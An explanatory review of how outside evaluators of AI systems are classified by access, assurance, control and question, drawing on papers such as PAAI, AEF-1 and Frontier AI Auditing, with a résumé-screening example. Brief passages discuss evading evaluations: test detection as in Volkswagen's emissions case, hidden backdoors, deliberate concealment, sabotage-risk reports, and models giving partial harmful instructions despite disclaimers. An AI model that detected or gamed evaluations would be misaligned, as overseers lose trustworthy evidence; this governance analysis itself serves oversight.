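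| AL3 | White-box: all internal activity, custom fine-tuning methods, the filters themselves | Comprehensive: breakdown of training data, full internal reports | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability; releases that depend on the result | "More innovative" |

The Code does not mention these levels. The paper matches them to the Code, but this is its own interpretation, so a developer that meets "best practice" does not necessarily comply with the Code. The lowest level also does not describe what evaluators usually get, since the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had far less than 20 business days. The paper, published in January, found no sign that outside evaluators had tried white-box methods on a closed model, but it describes AL2 as feasible for developers.

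Greater access can reduce false negatives, in which an evaluator misses a dangerous ability. If a model declines to write an attack program, for example, the evaluator may not know whether it lacks the ability or is only refusing. Testing a version without refusal training helps the evaluator find out, as does fine-tuning. More time also helps, because some abilities appear only after the evaluator has built suitable software around the model.

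A false positive is an ability that the evaluator overstates. An evaluator with time to repeat a test can separate a fluke from a stable result, and one with the training data can check whether the model solved a problem or remembered the answer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which impressed researchers by writing code that drew a unicorn. This looks less impressive if the training data contained many similar drawings.

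Access to a model's probabilities reduces both kinds of error because the results depend much less on chance. Suppose a screening model would advance a résumé 55% of the time under one name and 50% of the time under another. An evaluator who can only count answers needs about 1,560 answers for each name to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. With access to the probabilities, the evaluator can read both figures directly.

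The taxonomy treats its dimensions as poor substitutes for one another. For example, an evaluator with black-box access would still find it very hard to detect a backdoor, even with the full training data. Goyal and colleagues found that resources can sometimes substitute for each other, but they studied trade-offs of model access against queries and computing power, on tasks with a known right answer. A developer that refuses white-box access could reasonably offer more queries to an evaluator measuring a bias, but extra queries would be little help to one searching for a backdoor.

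### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* classifies audits of frontier developers by how much confidence their conclusions deserve. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each giving auditors more access than the one before.

| Level | Time and access | Confidence in the conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions of one system, output probabilities, a few documents and interviews | The auditor found no glaring problems but relied heavily on the company's statements | Abilities that only sophisticated testing would reveal; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
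| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of logs, records of decisions and incidents, interviews across departments | The auditor relied mainly on direct evidence and could catch negligence or cherry-picked results | Problems in areas it did not sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The conclusion is highly likely to be true, and most concealment would come to light | Tampered monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties |
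| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | The conclusion should hold even if a well-resourced company set out to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that a three-week test with black-box access found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor could also report that it had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. The paper estimates, with great uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2 $1 million or more, while the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January it described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4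 as infeasible.

The Access Levels (AL) describe what a developer provides for a test of a model, while the Assurance Levels (AAL) describe how far others can rely on conclusions about a company. AAL-1 includes output probabilities, which the Access Levels include only from AL2. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor, so a high Assurance Level does not mean that the company did well.

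The Assurance Levels also depend on more than access. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay the auditors. This is sensible because an auditor with full access to a company may still have reasons to ignore part of it.

### Upstream and downstream information

In the hiring example, the employer would learn little about its own recruitment from even an AAL-4 audit of the model developer. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, a paper about outside bodies that governments would license to check AI systems. They argue that a thorough check needs information from two places.

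Upstream information comes from the developer and concerns how it built and tested the system, including training data, design methods, version records, error rates before release, safeguards and interviews with the developer's staff. Downstream information comes from the organisations that deploy and use the system, including operating logs, complaints, incidents, and evidence of how people work with the system and oversee it. Deployers rarely have the upstream information, and developers tend to lack the downstream information, even when they deploy their own models. Often nobody collects the downstream information at all.

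An evaluator's access therefore cannot be described by a single point on a scale from black-box to white-box. The table shows who could answer some common questions about the screening system.

| Question | Evidence needed | Who holds it | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a change of name alone change the score? | Scores for paired résumés under the employer's settings | Nobody, until someone runs the test | The vendor and employer; an auditor with their permission; an outsider only in part, by applying for real jobs |
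| Do women pass the screen less often than men? | Real applications, scores and applicants' sex | The employer, and the vendor if it stores applications | The employer and vendor; an auditor they admit; a regulator or court that can compel disclosure |
| Do high scorers do better in the job? | Scores and later performance reviews | The employer, but only for people it hired | The employer and anyone it admits |
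| Does the model use race in ways that its explanations hide? | The model's internal activity | The model developer | The developer; an evaluator with white-box access; anybody, if the weights are public |
| Where did a bias come from? | Training data and methods; the vendor's prompts | The model developer and the vendor | Each for its own part; an outsider only if both cooperate |
| Did an update change the scores? | Version records; the same résumés scored before and after | The vendor, and the model developer for changes to the model | The vendor; the employer, if it keeps a set of test résumés and reruns it |
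| Do recruiters follow the ranking? | Decision logs; interviews with recruiters | The employer | The employer; an auditor or researcher it admits |

No evaluator can answer all of these questions alone, and some of the evidence does not exist. The employer never learns how well the people it rejected would have performed, so an audit of its records cannot show whether the software turned away good workers. To find out, the employer would have to hire some low scorers as an experiment.

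Relying on another organisation for data can hinder an audit. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which depended on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, to answer data requests about its algorithmic system. When the state's auditor asked for data, the agency failed to provide credible, complete and timely records, which hindered later audits.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that the law require developers to share upstream information with the evaluators of deployed systems. The developer and the deployer would each receive the findings about its own system, but not the other's confidential information. The proposal would also let evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a formal result. This seems important because a company could otherwise withhold records that would reveal a problem, then advertise that the evaluator had found none.

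### Evidence gathered without permission

Outsiders can collect some evidence without the vendor's or employer's cooperation. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes one method, the use of test accounts or "sock puppets", in which researchers write software that poses as users of an online platform and record how the platform treats them. In hiring, researchers could send matched fictitious applications to real vacancies. They would control every detail of the applications but see only invitations and rejections, so they could not separate the software's score from the recruiter's decision.

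Another method is scraping, in which software copies information from web pages in bulk. It suits systems whose outputs are public, such as search results. A scraper could collect an employer's job adverts, but résumé scores do not normally appear on public pages.

Users can also donate data. The New York University researchers whose accounts Facebook disabled in 2021 relied on volunteers who installed a browser extension that copied the political adverts Facebook showed them. Donated data come from real use, which test accounts can only imitate, but donors may differ from other users. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women pass the résumé screen, an impact ratio of 0.8. If 10% of successful applicants and 20% of rejected ones donate their results, researchers receive 5 successes and 10 rejections from men, and 4 successes and 12 rejections from women. In the donated data, the selection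 rates are 0.33 for men and 0.25 for women, an impact ratio of 0.75. The employer appears to fail the four-fifths rule, even though its true ratio satisfies the rule and men and women with the same result were equally likely to donate.

When a public body uses a system, outsiders may be able to obtain official records. ProPublica, a US news organisation, used records from a Florida county to study COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica argued that the program wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than White defendants. The developer disputed ProPublica's measure of fairness. The analysis did not require access to the software's inner workings.

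Outsiders who test a system without the company's permission may face legal action, and they can rarely explain the cause of what they find. However, the company cannot prepare for a test it does not know about.

### Leaks, trade secrets and secret tests

Developers resist deeper access largely because they fear leaks, and with some reason. Researchers have used the probabilities that a model assigns to words to work out hidden details of its architecture. An evaluator who knows how to bypass a company's safety filters has information that criminals would want. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* adds that evaluators who work for several developers might accidentally pass know-how from one to another.

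Casper and colleagues reply that other industries handle similar risks. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let auditors run white-box analyses remotely. It can also host auditors in secure rooms, much as nuclear facilities admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Some AI developers now plan to do this with embedded evaluators. Contracts and professional rules can bind AI auditors to secrecy, as they bind financial auditors. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since competitors regularly try to recruit them. *Frontier AI Auditing* points to company mergers, in which a separate "clean team" examines confidential information and takes no part in decisions where that information would create a conflict of interest.

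Bucknall and colleagues object that these safeguards protect only the developer, although evaluators have secrets too. They call this a "mutual privacy problem". The two sides have a conflict if the evaluator needs information that the developer wants to hide, such as the training data. The problem is mutual if the developer also needs information that the evaluator wants to hide. This can happen because the developer wants assurance that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits and protecting confidential material. To get it, the developer may watch the evaluator work and so see the test questions.

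Once a developer has a test's questions, they may end up in the training data, and the next model's score may then reflect memory more than ability. Knowledge of the method alone can be enough to defeat a test. Volkswagen's engineers knew the US emissions test so well that their software could detect it from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and the cars ran their emission controls properly only during the test. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when an evaluation is under way and controls the system throughout. When the creators of the ARC-AGI benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 model, they guarded against leaks by using a "semi-private" set of questions and keeping their fully private set away from the company's servers.

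Remote access is a weaker answer to leaks because a developer can, in principle, record everything that an evaluator runs on its servers. The developer may promise to keep no logs, but the evaluator may have no way to check. Under one proposal for remote audits, the developer would read and approve all of the auditor's code.

Letting developers see the tests may improve an evaluation, because they know their models best. After an early audit by the organisation that became METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept this drawback of secrecy, but reply that the developer could instead give the evaluator more information about the model, and that independence may be worth rediscovering a few things the developer already knows. They also respond to the complaint that the public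 cannot scrutinise secret tests, suggesting that an accreditation body could assess the evaluators.

Secure hardware might protect both the developer and the evaluator. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a device that would hide the model from the evaluator and the test from the developer, and release only the result. Researchers have built prototypes with existing technology. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports a trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, though only on small systems not in commercial use. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) considers secure hardware the most promising way to protect confidential inputs, but says it is unknown whether it can handle models with billions of parameters.

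Bucknall and colleagues also suggest a neutral intermediary that sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control over the evaluation.

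## Classification by control over the evaluation

An evaluator can have deep access to a developer without controlling what the public learns. In October 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR had deep access, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material, but readers can check only part of the reasoning behind them.

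Anthropic had a different kind of control over METR's (2026) shorter assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September. METR received no payment, so it might count as independent on that criterion alone, but it relied heavily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. It had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary before METR approved it.

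Some researchers would classify evaluators by who controls the evaluation. On this view, an outsider with good access still lacks independence if somebody else chooses the tests, runs the machines or can end the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that outside evaluators of frontier models currently depend on companies' goodwill, and sets the goal that their access and funding should be secure whatever they find. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a developer could also undermine an assessment by controlling the evaluator's notes or records.

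In the hiring example, suppose the university group tests the screening product through a free research account from the vendor. The group chooses its own résumés and publishes what it likes. But the vendor can close the account if a paper embarrasses it, and the group knows this when it decides what to test next.

### The PAAI framework

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, developed this position into a framework called PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence. They call an evaluation independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. Infrastructure here means computing power, access to models, test data, testing software, and the funding and agreements that keep these available. The definition therefore also covers pressure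 from a cloud company or a partner institute. Evaluators must also be able to run and repeat their tests and keep working over time.

The first dimension, power, has two parts. One is design authority, which is control over what to test and how. An evaluator with framework authority sets the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score the results. An evaluator with only content authority contributes tasks, data or languages under someone else's rules. For example, if an applicants' association writes 200 résumés for a bias test and the vendor decides how large a gap counts as bias, the association has content authority and the vendor has framework authority.

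The second part, infrastructure authority, is control over the resources an evaluation runs on. Adan and colleagues code an evaluator as having it if the evaluator controls those resources for the funded period and the provider cannot withdraw them at will. Under this rule, a philanthropic grant counts as the evaluator's own resource. Credits, which are free allowances of computing or model use from a technology company, give only partial authority because the company can cancel them. The university group could use a $20,000 grant to rent computers from any supplier, but it could use $20,000 of credits only on the provider's services and only for as long as the provider allowed. The distinction is reasonable but applies only while the grant lasts, since a group that hopes for a second grant also has a reason to please its funder.

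In this framework, access mostly concerns which evaluators are eligible, how long their access lasts, whether they can renew it, and what they may publish. It also covers whether they run the models themselves or only study outputs that others produced.

An evaluation is adequate if it is good enough for its purpose. Adan and colleagues distinguish technical adequacy (rigour and scale) from contextual validity (fit with the setting where people use the system). A large, careful test on English résumés could be technically adequate without showing much about how the system handles résumés in Kiswahili.

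Independence depends on the other three. Adan and colleagues ask whether evaluators can choose their targets without a provider's approval, publish freely, continue when new models appear, and look hard for failures without risking their access. They rate independence as none, minimal, partial or high, and record co-authorship separately because a person can be credited with contributing to an evaluation without being able to conduct one.

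### Four configurations of control

Combining the two kinds of authority gives four configurations.

| Who holds design authority | Who holds infrastructure authority | Configuration | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others, or others and the evaluator jointly | Others | Extractive collaboration | Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote tasks for a 2025 test of AI agents, but Singapore's institute ran them |
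| The evaluator | Others, or nobody | Dependent innovation | AfroBench, a benchmark covering 64 African languages, ran on credits from Google Cloud and OpenAI |
| The evaluator | The evaluator, at least in part | Constrained independence | Lelapa AI, a South African company, designed tests of its own language model and ran them on Microsoft credits |
| Others | The evaluator | Execution without design | The EU AI Office ran cybersecurity tests in the 2025 exercise, with no recorded part in designing them |

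The configurations call for different remedies. An evaluator in AfroBench's position mainly needs computing power and model access that nobody can withdraw. Kenya's institute would also need a say in the rules, which extra computing power would not provide.

### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues first applied PAAI to African evaluation projects dating from between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. They searched academic databases, policy reports and public code repositories, found more than 200 candidate sources, examined 47 in detail and included 12 projects. Each project had to evaluate something identifiable and concern African languages, institutions, users or settings. It also needed enough public documentation to cover at least two of the four dimensions. Three researchers coded every project separately and settled disagreements by discussion.

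Four projects were classed as extractive collaboration, five as dependent innovation and three as constrained independence. One of the extractive projects tested whether software developed in Barcelona could interpret fetal ultrasound scans from Africa. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans from 120 patients, and ten people from African institutions became co-authors for collecting images. Researchers in Spain designed the study and did all the analysis on a single consumer-grade graphics card, so expensive hardware does not explain the hospitals' limited role.

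Uhura is an example of dependent innovation. Masakhane, an African research community, translated two English benchmarks into six African languages and tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI, where several co-authors worked, provided free credits. The team designed the benchmark and published independently, but the companies could have cut off its access to the models.

Only two projects achieved high independence. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, used a Hewlett Foundation grant to study how much data speech-recognition software needs for two African languages. The grant paid for about 20 hours on high-end graphics processors. SAfriSenti, a South African university project on detecting sentiment in tweets, had no dedicated funding and used university computers, paid cloud services and volunteer annotators. An evaluator therefore does not always need a large budget to control its own work.

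Four projects had partial independence, one had minimal independence and one had none. Adan and colleagues did not rate the ultrasound study or a study of medical chatbots, because no African author helped design or analyse either one. The other two projects criticised or reviewed published work without running any models, so they were independent only in that analysis.

Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions partly build in the link between infrastructure authority and independence, because they count the ability to run tests as part of independence. They report one further finding from the cases, that design authority alone never raised independence above partial. But the definitions largely guarantee this too, because a project rates as partial if it controls design and publication but depends on infrastructure that somebody can withdraw. The study is better evidence of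 how often African evaluators are in this position than of how it affects their results. It does not show that Uhura's team softened any finding to please OpenAI.

The projects also differed in whose models they tested. All three in the constrained-independence group worked on models they had built or adapted, which makes them closer to first parties than to outside evaluators. Uhura tested other companies' closed models, so it could not have held full infrastructure authority under the coding rule. The study has no example of a highly independent outsider testing a company's closed model. Under the rule, such an outsider may not be able to qualify as highly independent unless the law or a firm contract secures its access.

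Some of the coding is hard to reconcile with the stated rule that credits give partial infrastructure authority. Adan and colleagues applied the rule to Lelapa, which had Microsoft credits, but they coded infrastructure authority as external for Uhura and AfroBench, which also used credits, and for IrokoBench, which combined credits with grants. The difference may be justified, since Lelapa had venture funding to fall back on and AfroBench relied on international partners to run its tests. If all three benchmarks had received the same code as Lelapa, they would have moved to constrained independence, and only the two projects that ran no models would have remained under dependent innovation. The ratings for independence would not need to change, but the boundary between the two groups seems less firm than it looks from the counts.

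Adan and colleagues looked up the terms of the access programmes that the projects had used, including programmes from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. None offered long-term access that renewed automatically, and no commercial programme made public its rules on what researchers could publish. An evaluator who wants to test each new version of a model must keep applying for access, often to the company that made the model.

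### Joint testing by national institutes

Scarce resources in Africa might explain these patterns. To check, Adan and colleagues studied a network whose members are mostly rich. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its members are nine countries and the European Union (NAAIMES, 2026).

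Adan and colleagues coded each institute's role in the three joint tests that the network had published by October 2026. The United States did not take part in the third test, so there are 29 records. The table shows how many times each institute had each role.

| Institute | Led all or part | Led or designed new parts | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
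| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kenya | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran models. Only Kenya and Canada have no recorded model runs. Canada translated prompts, checked answers and wrote analyses for Cantonese and Farsi, which was similar to Kenya's work on Kiswahili. Since Canada is a rich country, national income cannot fully explain who ran the tests.

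Kenya's role grew over time. The report on the first exercise, a pilot in November 2024, names only the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore, which led the pilot. They found that a model did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba, but the report mentions no African role in that analysis.

Singapore's institute led the second exercise, in February 2025, and had the control that a developer has in other cases. It tested two models in ten languages on its own platform, using more than 6,000 translated prompts, and wrote the guide for the people who checked the answers. The developers could not have withdrawn the models, because the weights of both were public. Kenyan staff checked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis for that language. They reported that models sometimes added a disclaimer but still gave partial harmful instructions.

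The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. Kenya gained content authority here. It wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and built tools for them. It also translated material into Kiswahili and helped analyse the cybersecurity results, and its staff became co-authors of the published paper. But Kenya still had no recorded infrastructure authority. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks and supplied the scoring instructions. Of the four non-lead institutes that designed new parts of the exercise, only Kenya ran no models.

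Adan and colleagues class this as extractive collaboration, which seems harsh because Kenya brought in risks that mattered to it. France was in a similar position in the second exercise, when it contributed a cybersecurity benchmark but has no recorded model runs. It ran its own tests in the third. Kenya and Canada may also have agreed to specialise. Adan and colleagues accept that documents cannot show whether a role was chosen or imposed, and that the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than the participants'. Their two studies also overlap, because Kenya's parts in the second and third exercises are two of the twelve African projects.

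The division of control may also have affected quality. In the third exercise, the AI models that scored the answers disagreed with human reviewers 15% to 41% of the time, depending on the scoring model. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The network has no Indian member, and Kenya had no control over the scoring, so the people best placed to notice these errors had little power to fix them. The second exercise fits this explanation less well, because disagreement was highest for Japanese, at 18.9%, even though Japan helped lead the exercise and ran its own tests. Adan and colleagues do not claim that the division of control caused the errors.

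### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1 is a standard and checklist for a single outside evaluation. Stosz, Elmgren, Foster and colleagues wrote it for the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, and the Forum published it in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, founded and chairs the Forum. The standard sets minimum conditions in four areas:

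- Access and resources: evaluators can at least put open-ended queries to the system, and ideally examine its internals. They also have enough time and computing power to explore and repeat tests.
- Conflicts of interest: the system's provider has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator discloses other potential conflicts.
- Analytic autonomy: the evaluator decides the scope and methods and how to present the results.
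- Transparency: the evaluator explains its methods and results well enough for readers to interpret them.

SecureBio, which tests whether models could help people misuse biology, helped write AEF-1 and describes how it applies the standard. It asks developers for versions of a model without safety filters and says in its reports if its access was insufficient. Developers see a report before publication and can flag confidential business information for removal, but they cannot remove a result to hide poor performance. SecureBio says whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

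An evaluator uses AEF-1 to check whether one evaluation met these conditions, whereas PAAI is for checking whether the evaluator's circumstances allow it to meet them repeatedly and on its own terms. The university group with the free account might satisfy AEF-1 this year if the vendor gave it enough access and didn't interfere with its report. It would still be dependent under PAAI, because the vendor could refuse access to next year's version.

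Adan and colleagues also compared the African projects with AEF-1. None of the eight evaluations with an African evaluator documented all of the minimum conditions. They add that few academic evaluations anywhere would do so, and that the standard fits some of the projects poorly because it was written for outside tests of developers' systems. Sunbird and SAfriSenti came closest, and were held back by limited funding rather than a provider's restrictions.

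AEF-1 has also drawn criticism over independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, describes most of the Forum's twelve members as closely tied to the AI industry through their funders and staff. In a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman points out that the clause on control mentions only the provider of the system under test, so a rival developer could control the evaluator without breaking it, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares the rival held. The checklist also asks whether staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently did or are discussing a job. METR answered "No" to the question about current work in its assessment of Anthropic, even though one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

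Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 cannot deal with an evaluator's fear that a critical report will cost it future access. PAAI handles this better because it counts the ability to criticise a provider without losing access as part of independence. But public documents rarely show whether an evaluator has this fear or whether it changed a finding. Contract terms are usually secret, so Adan and colleagues had to rely on outward signs such as a programme's renewal rules. Their planned interviews with evaluators should help.

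PAAI omits some things that outsiders need. Adan and colleagues list legitimacy, transparency and legal protection for auditors. A researcher without legal protection can design and pay for an entire test using paired résumés, but the vendor's lawyers may still stop it.

Evaluators who control a test can still choose questions that do not suit the setting. Uhura, for example, translated questions written in English. AfroBench adapted many of its tasks from English datasets, so a low score in one of its 64 languages may reflect a fault in the adapted test rather than a weakness in the model.

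## Classification by the question and the place of use

Some researchers start with the question that needs answering, then ask who is best placed to answer it. Anyone with an account can check whether a model gives the same résumé the same score twice. But an evaluator has to watch recruiters at work to learn whether they rely on the scores too much. An organisation may therefore be the right evaluator for one question and the wrong one for another, even if its income, access and control over the work stay the same.

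### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) sorts evaluations into three layers, each covering more of a system's surroundings than the last. The capability layer covers the AI system's outputs and its technical parts, such as training data and filters. The human interaction layer covers what happens when people use the system, such as whether it works for them and whether they trust it too much. The systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment.

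The main example is misinformation. A capability test can measure how often a system produces false statements. Researchers have to study users to find out whether those statements mislead anyone, because that depends on who reads them and how clearly the product labels them. Any damage to public knowledge depends on such things as fact-checkers and how people share news.

In the hiring example, a capability test might compare scores for paired résumés. A human interaction test might give recruiters the same applications with and without the scores, to see whether they overlook good applicants whom the software ranks low. A systemic study might examine the effects of many employers buying products that use the same model. Those employers might all reject an applicant whom the model underrates, and no single employer's records would show that the others had done the same.

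Weidinger and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, match each layer to the organisations best placed to evaluate it.

| Layer | Best placed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Model developers | They know most about what they are building and can change it |
| Human interaction | Application developers, such as the screening vendor | They can test the product with its users and may hold data on how people use it |
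| Systemic impact | Governments, civic groups and other outsiders | They have specialist knowledge and public data, and governments are responsible for long-term public safety |

These matches are approximate. Weidinger and colleagues see good reasons for outsiders to test capabilities as well, and they note that one company often builds both the model and the product. They do not give the employer a separate layer, although only the employer can easily observe its recruiters.

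The organisation that knows most about a system often has the most to lose from a bad result. Weidinger and colleagues partly address this conflict of interest by separating the evaluations that guide development from those that assure the public. Developers tend to tune a system to any test they run often, so other people should write the tests meant to assure the public and keep them secret from the developers.

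Evaluators need not work through the layers in order. Economists, for example, can study the effects of comparable technologies before a system's release. But when Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations of generative AI they knew of, up to October 2023, they found that most tested capabilities and few covered human interaction or systemic impact. About 75% covered text output, and none covered video. The survey is now three years old, so the counts are out of date.

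### Choosing who designs an evaluation

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo from the University of Oxford, ask who should design tests of AI models, which may be a different organisation from the one that runs them. They compare four approaches:

- A government institute designs the evaluation itself. It can use classified information and is independent of AI companies, but the work is expensive and does little to help other evaluators develop.
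- A government institute works with experts it hires. This adds specialist knowledge and still allows access to classified information, but it is also expensive and takes coordination.
- A public body, foundation or AI company funds outsiders to design their own evaluations. They can experiment and repeat each other's work, but the government has less control over quality.
- An AI company designs the evaluation. It has the expertise and can do the work cheaply, but it has a conflict of interest.

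The memo's abstract mentions nine criteria for choosing between these approaches, but the memo lists only eight. Four concern the risk: the specialist knowledge needed, the sensitivity of the information, the urgency, and how important it is that the designer really wants to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: the model access needed, the cost, the technical skill needed, and how easily a public body could verify that the evaluation works.

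Thurnherr and colleagues apply the criteria in two steps. They first ask who could design the evaluation, then which of those candidates would be quickest and which would be independent enough, given how serious the risk is. If a candidate's interests conflict with the public's, they also ask whether a public body would notice a bad evaluation, and how soon.

One example is a test of whether a model could help someone develop a biological weapon using public information. A suitable method is a human-uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people with a task that could contribute to misuse. The designers would need expertise in biology, and few people have experience with such tests. They would not need classified information, a large budget or deep access to the model, unless the developer planned to publish its weights. Government institutes, outside groups and AI companies might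 therefore all be able to design the study.

Suitability narrows the choice of evaluator. The harm could be very large and would fall mostly on people outside the company, so the company's incentives match the public's poorly. A model might also contribute to the harm in many uncertain ways, which favours having several groups design tests. Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that public bodies should fund several outside groups, and perhaps also require AI companies to design tests that others can verify. If the question concerned detailed instructions for advanced weapons, and the test needed classified information and extensive model access, they would assign it to government institutes.

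Asking about capability and suitability separately is better than asking only who is best placed, because an expert with a conflict of interest can be capable but unsuitable. But the criteria have no weights, so an official who cares most about speed could reach a different answer from one who cares most about independence. Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is not detailed enough to guide every decision. It also includes no approach led by a deployer, which is understandable for biological weapons but leaves nobody to design a study of an employer's recruiters.

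### Producing evidence and judging it

Somebody also has to decide what the results mean. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes "fact generation" from "evidence analysis". METR and the UK AI Security Institute generate facts when they test models for dangerous capabilities. METR analysed evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

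Buck doubts that one organisation needs to do both jobs, since the skills seem very different. For example, Buck sees little benefit in having the specialists who try to break into a company's computers work for the organisation that makes the overall assessment. Buck also expects that, when the risks are greatest, AI companies will produce most of the relevant facts and outsiders only a few. Anyone judging a company's overall risk would then have to combine a lot of evidence, and any one outside test would be a small part of it. Buck finds it odd that *Frontier AI Auditing* and similar papers so often treat the two jobs as one.

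The same division makes sense in hiring. A university group can measure a gap between scores for White and Black names, but a court deciding whether the employer broke the law would also need to know how the employer used the scores and whether the scores were related to the job.

The separation has a drawback. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that interpreting a result accurately can require detailed knowledge of the test's design. A judge who did not know that every test résumé came from a recent graduate could easily draw the wrong conclusion about older applicants. The people who produce the evidence therefore have to pass on the details of the test's design along with the score.

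Kalkar and colleagues divide the roles differently. They would let an outside verification body both run tests and decide whether a system meets set requirements. But they call its findings "evidence, not verdicts", and leave regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to decide what happens next, including whether a product stays on the market.

Whoever judges the evidence must also decide what to do when a company discloses little. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated AI companies, initially gave Google a poor mark for security because Google had disclosed little about it. According to Buck, some staff at Google DeepMind then considered the ratings less credible. But if an assessor makes its best guess instead, a company with unusually bad security does better by staying silent. A formal finding of "insufficient evidence", which Kalkar and colleagues favour, avoids both problems for the evaluator,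 though a customer must still decide whether to buy.

### Labels that change with the object

An evaluator can have different relationships to the things it evaluates, even if it uses the same staff, data and methods for each. The employer, for example, is a second party when it evaluates the vendor's product but a first party when it evaluates its own hiring, and this affects how far others should trust its results.

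Suppose an analyst at the employer runs 500 past applications through the screening product and finds that women score as highly as men. The employer could use this result to claim that the product scores its applicants evenly. This claim is fairly credible, because the employer is a customer and would want to know if the product were faulty. The employer could also use the result to claim that its hiring is fair. This claim is less credible, because the employer is reporting on itself and has reason to fear a lawsuit. The evidence for it is also weaker, since the analyst did not examine the cut-off score or the recruiters' decisions.

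The vendor's position can change too. When it compares models before choosing one, it has a strong reason to find their faults. Once it has designed a product around a model and promised customers that the product is safe, a fault in the model becomes the vendor's own problem. Whether to discount a finding for self-interest therefore depends on what the evaluator is making a claim about.

Kalkar and colleagues would have the verification record for every finding name the version of the system, its permitted uses, the people it affects, and anything the evaluator left out. A finding about one employer's use of the product would not automatically apply to another's, and a new version of the model would require a new review. This would prevent the vendor from using one good result to sell every later version, though it could be expensive for a vendor that updates its product every few weeks.

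### The case for evaluating systems in use

Kalkar and colleagues argue that current plans for outside verification focus too much on frontier developers and catastrophic risks. They think this confuses the question of whom to evaluate with the question of whose decisions the evidence should support. Organisations that use AI need to know how it affects their work, staff and customers. In a survey that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function.

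Kalkar and colleagues' simplest example is a single model that one organisation uses to screen job applicants and another uses to draft emails. The screening may need an outside evaluator even if the email drafting does not, and nobody could work that out by testing the model alone. For a low-risk use, they accept that a developer's own tests or existing rules may be enough without outside verification. They worry that governments will pay for a profession that is good at answering developers' questions but of little help to schools or employers. Two of the four run an initiative for testing AI in real-world conditions, so they have some stake in the argument.

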